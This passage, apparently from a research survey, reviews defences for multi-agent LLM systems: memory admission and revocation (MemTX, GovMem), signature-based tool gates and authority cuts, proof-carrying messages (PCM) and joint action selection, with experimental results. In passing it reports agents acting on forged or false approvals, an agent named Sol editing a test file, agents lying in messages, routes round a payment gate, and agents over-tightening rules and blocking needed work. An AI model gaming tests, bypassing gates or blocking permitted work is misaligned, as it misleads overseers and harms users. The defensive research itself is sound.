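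In these runs, nearly all the false claims came from the documents the researchers supplied, and sharing mostly added repetition. This couldn't affect what entered the store, because the gate admitted everything. Repetition might matter more under a rule that counts support, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with one.

### Undoing a false record

No rule in the benchmark removed a claim after admitting it, so all 1,695 false beliefs admitted across the tests stayed in memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a retraction has to reach every derived copy, and that research on shared memory rarely tests this.

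MemTX, a system that several of the benchmark's researchers had built earlier, is an exception. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, borrow from databases the idea that a write can stay tentative until it passes certain checks. It works in four steps:

1. An agent saves a draft, along with its source, the agent's confidence, who may read it and which earlier records it came from.
2. When the agent submits the draft, the software checks that the agent's confidence is at least 0.6 or that the source has high authority, that the record is still valid, that it doesn't conflict with another record, and that nothing it came from is about to be withdrawn.
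3. Before an irreversible action such as a refund, the software blocks the call if relevant drafts are still waiting for a decision.
4. If someone later revokes a record, the software follows the links to everything that came from it. It revokes the beliefs, sets aside summaries so that agents can rebuild them, and logs any actions that someone must reverse or can no longer undo.

If the intake agent wrongly saves "Taxi, $100, approved" with 80% confidence, and no other record disagrees, the note could pass every check in the second step. MemTX therefore offers little protection against a first, confident mistake. It mainly helps after someone discovers the error, because revoking the note would also set aside the reporting agent's summary and flag the $100 payment. The software can't get the money back, but the company would know which payments depended on the false approval.

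The researchers tested MemTX on five models with 90 invented cases, 60 of them traps and 30 ordinary tasks that a cautious system might wrongly block. In one trap, an agent tries to publish a risk score for investors that is based partly on another agent's private credit records. On four of the models, MemTX completed 11 to 13 percentage points more cases correctly than the best of eight alternatives. On GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX scored 75.6% and the best alternative 77.8%, a difference too small to show which is better.

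The researchers also ran 24 refund tasks in which acting on a wrong record would cause irreversible harm. MemTX prevented all such harm on every model, while the alternatives allowed it in 12.5% to 50% of tasks. On 56 harder cases that combined several failures, MemTX scored 88% to 93% on the four stronger models, and no alternative scored above 77%. MemTX's score on the main tests fell by about 11 points when the researchers removed any one of three features, namely the ability to follow and repair derived records, the conflict check, and the rule that derived records inherit privacy restrictions.

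These results are probably biased in favour of MemTX, because its designers built the cases around failures it was meant to handle and wrote their own versions of the rival systems. They also checked more than 5.5 million possible states of the software and found no violation of its rules, but those rules are narrow. Even the strictest version of the action check requires only that the store contain some fully approved record, even one unrelated to the action. The main tests used a weaker version without this requirement.

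Two of the harder tests exposed gaps in all nine systems. In one, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, and every system failed every case with every model. MemTX can repair only recorded links. Unrecorded links could be a common problem, since most false claims from Llama agents in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark repeated something without citing a source.

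In the second, the software correctly rejected an outdated record, but the agent tried again. The newer record was already visible when the agent started its retry, so the software no longer treated the outdated one as late. It instead compared the authority of the two sources and could accept the outdated record. On three of the five models, no system reliably stopped this.

### Sending repeated claims to a person

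MemTX sends conflicts to a person for review when two sources have equal authority. GovMem sends many more claims to review because it treats repetition as suspicious. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem as a way to decide which lessons from agents' past work should become lasting memories. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier message, looks for evidence against the claim, and checks whether the claim applies beyond the original task. It then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

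In a synthetic test, 60% of the memories that a simple frequency rule promoted were false, compared with 4% of those GovMem promoted. GovMem sent 15% of candidates to review. Qi and colleagues then used 120 candidates from their own project. People had judged 67 of them safe to save. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Rule | Saved automatically | Unsafe ones among these | Sent to review |
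|---|---|---|---|
| Count separate sources and check scope | 105 | 39 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 45 |
| Review every claim whose sources aren't independent | 61 | 2 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 83 |

GovMem was slightly safer than the simple rule of sending every claim that lacks independent sources to review, but it needed 24 more reviews and automatically saved only about half as many good memories. On this evidence, a company would prefer GovMem only if it valued the more detailed records it keeps. The same simple rule did poorly in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where claims sent for review stayed out of the store. A real reviewer might have approved some of the true claims the rule lost there.

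GovMem looked much worse on work from outside the project. The researchers collected records from two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and picked out 133 candidates that seemed especially important to check. These included 72 that GovMem's rule for independent evidence would have promoted and 11 that had passed an extra verification step. People rejected 114 of the 133, including all 11 that had passed verification, wanted further review for 19 and approved none. The software had often counted routine test output, warnings or lists of files as proof of a claim.

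The researchers chose suspicious and borderline cases, so the result doesn't show that coding agents never produce memories worth saving. They planned an experiment on whether false memories change agents' later decisions, but hadn't run it.

Human review isn't a perfect standard either. Two reviewers labelled the 133 candidates separately and agreed on only 59% of them. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a claim or investigate it further, and they never agreed that a candidate was safe to save.

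## Checks on what agents may do

Even careful reviewers may let a false approval into shared memory, and a payments agent that reads it can then call the payment tool. The tool is the last place to stop the payment. A tool-side gate is ordinary software that intercepts an agent's call and lets it take effect only with valid authorization. Zhang's experiment with the forged note had no such gate, and Sol edited the test file in two runs.

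### Who can speak, sign and act

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* describes a team of agents using three separate structures:

- The communication graph shows which agents can deliver messages to which others.
- The authorization hypergraph lists, for each protected action, the groups of principals whose signatures together authorize it. (A graph links things in pairs, while a hypergraph can link groups of any size.)
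- The execution graph shows who can request each action, and whether a gate checks the request.

A principal here is any person, service or agent that holds its own signing credential. In the $100 taxi example, the intake agent can send messages but can't sign approvals or call the payment tool, so it appears only in the communication graph. The payments agent can request payments but can't approve them, and the manager can approve them without having access to the payment tool.

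When the payments agent requests an action x, it submits a proof π, which contains signed statements. Let S(π) be the set of different principals whose signatures are authentic, and let 𝒬ₓ be the list of groups that can authorize x. The gate accepts the proof if

Bind(π) and Fresh(π) and, for some group Q in 𝒬ₓ, Q ⊆ S(π)

| Condition | What the gate checks | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The signatures cover this claim, action, object, version and scope | Using approval of a $40 train ticket to pay for the taxi |
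| Freshness | The proof is within its time limits | Reusing last month's approval |
| Qualified signers | The signers include a group that can authorize the action | Paying on the intake agent's word, or counting the manager's signature twice |

The gate verifies the signatures, so an agent gains nothing by writing "signed by the manager" in its request. But none of the three conditions tests whether the signed claim is true. The freshness check measures only the proof's age, so an approval that the manager signed ten minutes ago and withdrew five minutes ago may still pass it.

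### How many signers an attacker needs

The authority cut is the size of the smallest group that can authorize an action:

κ(x) = the smallest |Q| among the groups Q in 𝒬ₓ

The cut is the number of principals an attacker would have to compromise to get a false claim past the gate. If the manager alone can approve the taxi, the cut is one, and anyone who steals the manager's key can produce a valid proof. If the rule requires any two of the manager, the department head and the finance officer, the cut is two, and an attacker would have to steal two of their keys to get an unapproved payment through.

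The cut doesn't measure everything that matters about a rule. Suppose that each principal has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 90% chance of being available to sign, and that all these events are independent.

| Rule | Authority cut | Chance that an attacker can produce a false proof | Chance that enough signers are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager signs | 1 | 5% | 90% |
| Two named people both sign | 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
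| Any two of three people sign | 2 | 0.7% | 97% |

The last two rules have the same cut, but the two-of-three rule gives an attacker three possible pairs to target instead of one. In return, it lets honest work continue when one person is away.

The cut also depends on strong assumptions. Each principal must control its own credential, and honest principals must never sign a false claim they have no support for. If two of the three keys are on the same server, one break-in is enough to get past the gate. The second assumption is especially doubtful when the signers are LLM agents. Three agents running on the same model and reading the same expense form could all mistake "submitted" for "approved", and the gate would accept their signatures even though nobody had compromised them.

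### Changing the route or the message

The researchers tested parts of this framework separately, using invented tasks and four models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super 120B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each task had two versions. The acting agent saw the same claim in both, such as "the expense is approved", but it was true in only one. The agent could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. The agent could not tell the versions apart, so the experiments measure how readily models act on a claim, not how well they detect false ones.

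In one experiment, the researchers changed a message's route through the team but kept its final text the same. They ran 120 tasks on all four models. None of the 27 comparisons between routes showed a large effect, which they defined as a difference of at least 10 percentage points that was unlikely to be due to chance. The acting agent read identical text and got no information about the route, so the route had little opportunity to affect its behavior, and the experiment is mainly useful as a control.

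In a second experiment, with 30 tasks, the agents along the route could rewrite the message. The table compares two of the four routes, A and D, under one authorization rule. It shows how much more or less often the action took effect on route D than on route A when the claim was false.

| Model | First run | Repeat with the tasks in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −33.3 points | −40.0 points |
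| Claude Sonnet 5 | −16.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0 points | −3.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +6.7 points | +6.7 points |

Valid proofs reached the end of route D in at least 97.5% of cases, so lost proofs can't explain much of GPT-5.4's drop. The rewritten messages probably made it less likely to act. But the routes differed in several ways besides length, and the wording changed with the route, so the experiment can't establish the cause. Ten of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect, but no single effect appeared in three or more models. A company therefore couldn't use these results to choose a safe route for its own agents.

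### Authenticated delegation

A signature could make a model more willing to act on a claim, or it could help the model act on true claims and ignore false ones. In a study with 24 tasks, the researchers separated these possibilities by comparing unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated source that also had delegated authority. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the study's data quality checks.

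Both models chose the action much more often when delegation was authenticated. When the claim was false, authenticated delegation raised the share of trials in which Claude chose the action by 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points, and Nemotron's share by 33.3 to 37.5 points. The increases for true claims were within 4.2 points of those for false claims, a difference equivalent to one task out of 24.

This isn't necessarily bad, because a company that delegates authority to an agent usually wants others to act on that agent's approvals. Whether the company gains overall depends on how often those approvals are wrong and how much a wrong payment costs. The models had no other information that could have revealed the false claims, so a signature could only raise or lower their trust in all the claims, true or false.

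### Identity labels without authority

The delegation study changed identity and authority together, so it couldn't show the effect of identity alone. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 60 tasks, in which no label gave permission for the action. They planned to include GPT-5.4 but didn't complete its pilot. Claude never chose the action under any label, whether the claim was true or false. The table shows how often the other two models chose it.

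| What accompanied the claim | Nemotron, false claim | Nemotron, true claim | Llama, false claim | Llama, true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0% | 56.7% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Wording that asserted authority | 50.0% | 46.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| The source's verified identity | 0% | 0% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Source details that were out of date or out of scope | 0% | 0% | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Similar-looking details that gave no authority | 83.3% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

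A verified identity had no effect on Llama and stopped Nemotron from acting at all. Nemotron may simply be sensitive to small changes in formatting or wording, since the last label, which was supposed to mean nothing, made it act far more often than no label did. Its result with a verified identity therefore doesn't show that it distinguishes identity from permission.

Llama responded sensibly to outdated or out-of-scope details by acting about half as often, but it still acted on nearly half of these claims. The reduction was about the same for true and false claims.

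In one study, Claude became more willing to act when a source had delegated authority, while in the other it never acted when a source had only an identity. A careful agent should behave this way, although the studies used different tasks and so can't be compared directly. Because Claude never acted on identity alone, it also acted on none of the true claims.

### Requests with invalid proofs

In the main test of the gate, the researchers gave each model 240 cases with a false claim and an invalid proof. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 2 cases (0.8%) and Claude in none. Nemotron requested it in 125 (52.1%) and Llama in 130 (54.2%). The gate let none of these requests through.

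The zero follows from the design, because every proof was invalid, every request went through the gate, and the gate refuses invalid proofs. A different model couldn't have changed the result. The request rates are more informative, since they show how much would go wrong if the gate had a gap. The guarantee covers only actions that have to pass through the gate. For example, a payments agent that also has a command line and the bank password could pay the taxi driver without using the payment tool.

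After the 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model a new, authoritative record of the true state, and it chose a safe step every time. This suggests that even Nemotron and Llama can recover when they receive the right information. The test doesn't show what they would do after a refusal without such a record, when they might try again or look for another way to finish the task.

Models could sometimes recognise a bad proof themselves. In a further test with ten kinds of defect, only the reuse of an old proof greatly reduced requests in at least three models. The reduction was 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can read an old date or a wrong name, but it can't tell from the text that a cryptographic signature is invalid, which only software that verifies the signature can detect.

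### Valid proofs of false claims

The gate does not help if compromised signers approve a false claim. The researchers varied the number of compromised principals under three rules and measured how often Claude and Nemotron requested the action when the claim was false.

| Model and rule | Authority cut | None compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one signer | 1 | 0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
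| Claude, two required signers | 2 | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude, two of three | 2 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron, one signer | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron, two required signers | 2 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron, two of three | 2 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude requested the action only when there were enough compromised signers to authorize it. Nemotron requested it in 40% to 50% of trials even with no compromised signers, when no valid proof of the false claim could exist. A gate would stop all of those Nemotron requests, but it would let through Claude's requests when the compromised signers had supplied a valid proof of the false claim.

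Under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action in only 3.3% of trials with two compromised signers, but it also acted on only 0.8% of true approvals. It appears to have held back almost regardless of whether the signers were honest, so the low rate isn't good evidence that the rule protects against compromised signers. A company would also have to count the legitimate payments it lost, as with verifiers that wrongly refuse true claims.

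In another experiment, with 80 tasks, however, Llama completed every legitimate action under all three rules. When the claim was false, it committed the action in 0% of trials with too few compromised signers to meet the rule and in 100% of trials with enough. In the taxi example, two compromised principals could sign "approved" under the two-of-three rule, and the gate would correctly accept their proof and pay $100 that nobody owed.

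These clean results come from a selected model. The researchers also tried Claude and Nemotron, which answered in the right format but failed checks on their behavior. They excluded both and acknowledge that these checks could have removed models for being cautious. Llama's 0% also doesn't show how often it refuses in general, since it acted on 98.3% of unsigned false claims and requested 54.2% of actions with invalid proofs in the other experiments. The study is best read as showing that the mechanism works with a model that follows it.

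The researchers also tried to study communication, authorization and execution together. Some agents that forwarded messages broke the required format, and the original checks missed this because they looked only at the final agent. The researchers excluded that study from their findings, so they have no end-to-end measurement of how a false message, the signing rule and the gate interact in one working team. All the tasks were synthetic, so the percentages don't show how often real companies would face these failures.

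### Checking the fact as well as the signature

Checking a claim against an authoritative record is one way to stop a valid proof of a false claim. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* suggests combining this check with authentication of the source and authorization for the specific action, but doesn't test the combination.

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an LLM proposes an action in a fixed format and a symbolic guard, a program that applies exact rules, permits or denies it. The guard checks the authoritative state, never an LLM-written summary. In the taxi example, it could look up the manager's decision in the approvals database. An attacker with two stolen signing keys would then also have to change the database.

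If the manager withdraws an approval just after the guard finds it, the payment could still go through. Nasiri and colleagues therefore require the system to check the action and record it against the same version of the state, or to check again if the state has changed. They also require a lasting record of each intended outside action and a safe way to repeat or compensate for it, in case the software crashes halfway through a payment. A person can approve an exception, but this creates a new action or rule that the guard must check.

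The design has no experimental results yet. The paper proves properties of a simplified model in which agents exchange secrets in pairs, but doesn't report a working implementation. The guard would also be only as reliable as the database.

### How a message can carry its proof

Agents also need a way to pass evidence to each other. Bravish Ghosh of Cygnux Labs designed *PCM* for this purpose. In the paper's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81, and claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order. The process works as follows:

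1. Agent A asks for a grant, which is a signed permission with exact terms. This one would let A request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour, without passing the permission on.
2. A separate service, called the attesting signer, records A's request in a log and asks Alice. The signer holds all the keys, and agents can't write to its log.
3. Alice approves. The signer records her answer and signs the grant.
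4. Agent A writes a message asking for $120. It attaches the grant and the log records that support its claim about Alice. The signer then signs the whole message as coming from A, and would refuse if A had used another agent's name.
5. Software on B's side checks the signatures and verifies that the records really are in the log. It also checks that the message is new and meant for B, and that a $120 refund on order 81 fits the grant.
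6. The software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, then accepts the message, accepts it with a warning that something is unproven, or rejects it.

In the demonstration, small changes to the message led to different results.

| What A sends | What B's software decides |
|---|---|
| A request for $120, with the records of Alice's approval | Accept |
| The same request, plus a claim that the refund tests passed, with no evidence | Accept, with the test claim unproven |
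| The request for $120, with one altered log record | Reject |
| A request for $500, with the same approval | Reject, because the grant's limit is $200 |

### Which records count

A record can prove an agent's claim only if something other than that agent determined the record's content. For example, a record can count as proof that the refund tests passed if a separate program ran them and reported the result. If agent A runs the tests and reports the result itself, the signer logs the report but marks it as A's own, and the claim stays unproven no matter how many such reports A attaches. A's signature wouldn't help, because it shows only who made the report.

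Records of approvals need extra care because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. Agent A could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, and then cite her approval as evidence for a refund. An early draft of the protocol accepted such evidence. The current version requires three linked records: the decision about what A wanted to do, the request to Alice, and her answer. A company can also require proof that the approval covers the request in the message. Ghosh added this option after tests in which an approval for a $5 refund supported a request for $50.

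If a grant allows delegation, the agent that holds it can pass on the same permission or a narrower one. An agent with a $200 limit could give another agent a limit of $150, but not $250. Unlike the supervisors in MasDrift, the agent couldn't lose the user's limit by paraphrasing it. However, the grant protects only limits that fit into fixed fields, such as an amount, an order number or a date. Agents could also pass on too little permission, as they did in MasDrift when they tightened the rules at each step and blocked necessary work.

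### What the tests found

Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages from runs in which software really ran tests, fetched web pages, wrote files and recorded people's answers. Of these, 712 contained lies, including invented events, altered records, expired grants and reused old messages. Ghosh set four goals before the first run, and the final version met two.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept no lies | Accepted 10 of 712 (1.4%) |
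| Prove at least 99% of honest claims with suitable records | Proved 76 of 78 (97.4%) |
| Never prove a claim from the agent's own report alone | Left all 72 unproven |
| Get the same result from two separately written verifiers | They agreed on all 926 messages |

All ten accepted lies used real evidence that was out of date. In five, the evidence was a passing test run, but someone had since changed the code and the tests then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. The two honest claims that failed the check were about web pages. The agent had reached the website, but the site returned a "page not found" error, which the software counted as a failed call.

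The 1.4% figure probably makes the protocol look better than it is. In the first run, the software accepted 23 of 687 lies, and 13 of those 23 didn't involve outdated evidence. Ghosh then fixed the weaknesses, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. A new set of lies from someone else would be a stronger test. The figure also isn't an estimate of how often a real agent would deceive another, because most of the lies were deliberate edits to messages.

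Ghosh also compared the protocol with models of six existing protocols, which accepted between 504 and all 712 of the lies. He built these models from the published specifications and didn't run the products. Many of the existing protocols check who sent a message or authorized a purchase, but don't try to establish whether tests passed or an agent wrote a file. The comparison shows that they lack this kind of evidence, but it is less informative about how well they do their intended jobs.

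The protocol adds little delay. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, and the software verifies it in about a millisecond, though the sender may wait about a second for the log to update. Setting up the signer and routing important tool calls through separate programs is likely to be the larger burden for a company.

The benchmark measured the verification software's decisions, not what an LLM agent did next. The software rejected 626 lies, accepted 76 with a warning that something was unproven, and accepted ten outright. If agent B can issue refunds freely, it might issue one despite the warning, much as Nemotron and Llama requested actions with invalid proofs. To prevent this, the refund tool would need its own check that blocks payment unless the software has proven the required claims.

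### What remains unprovable

The accepted lies point to a basic limit of *PCM*, which is that a record can prove that something happened but not that it is still true. The sender chooses which records to attach, so it can include a successful test and leave out a later failure. For the same reason, the receiver can't prove that something never happened. It can refuse old evidence and check a file's current contents if it has the file. Ghosh has designed a future version that would require the sender to include every record of its run since the event, but this would still miss changes made in other runs.

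The current version has no way to revoke a permission, so if Alice changes her mind, A can keep using it until it expires, which can take up to 24 hours. A genuine approval also doesn't show that Alice had accurate information. If A tells her that a parcel never arrived and she approves the refund, the records will prove that she approved it, but not whether the parcel arrived.

A proven test result can be misleading too, because it shows only that a particular command finished successfully, and some commands succeed without running any of the relevant tests. The receiver has to decide in advance which tests it will accept.

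Finally, the signer uses one main key to sign messages, grants and the records behind them, so anyone who obtains that key can forge all three. An attacker needs to compromise only this one service, even if the company requires several people to approve each refund. Outside witnesses can make forged records harder to hide, but they don't check messages or grants.

### Agreeing before acting

A team can also check actions by having its agents choose them together. In *CoAct*, agents work independently with stateless tools, which only look things up or calculate, and share useful findings as short messages in a common memory. The agents jointly select any stateful action, one that changes something others can see or use, before anyone takes it.

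Joint selection gives the team a chance to catch a mistake that a gate would miss. If the manager had signed an approval for the wrong taxi expense, the gate would accept the signature, but an agent that had read the receipt could object before the payment. Joint selection could also prevent two agents from paying the same expense separately.

Agreement between agents doesn't authorize an action unless the company has made those agents qualified signers. If every agent has read the same false "approved" note in shared memory, they may all agree to pay. During the Hugging Face attack, agents even treated silence from their peers as consent. A tool-side gate would require the manager's signature no matter how many agents supported the payment.

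In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and assistance for users, *CoAct* outperformed a single agent, agents that worked in parallel without communicating, and teams that communicated without a fixed structure. Larger teams and stronger models didn't always do better. The tests measured how well the teams completed their tasks, so they don't show whether joint selection reduces unauthorized actions. A company could use both checks by having the agents agree on a payment before the gate verifies that the manager has approved it.
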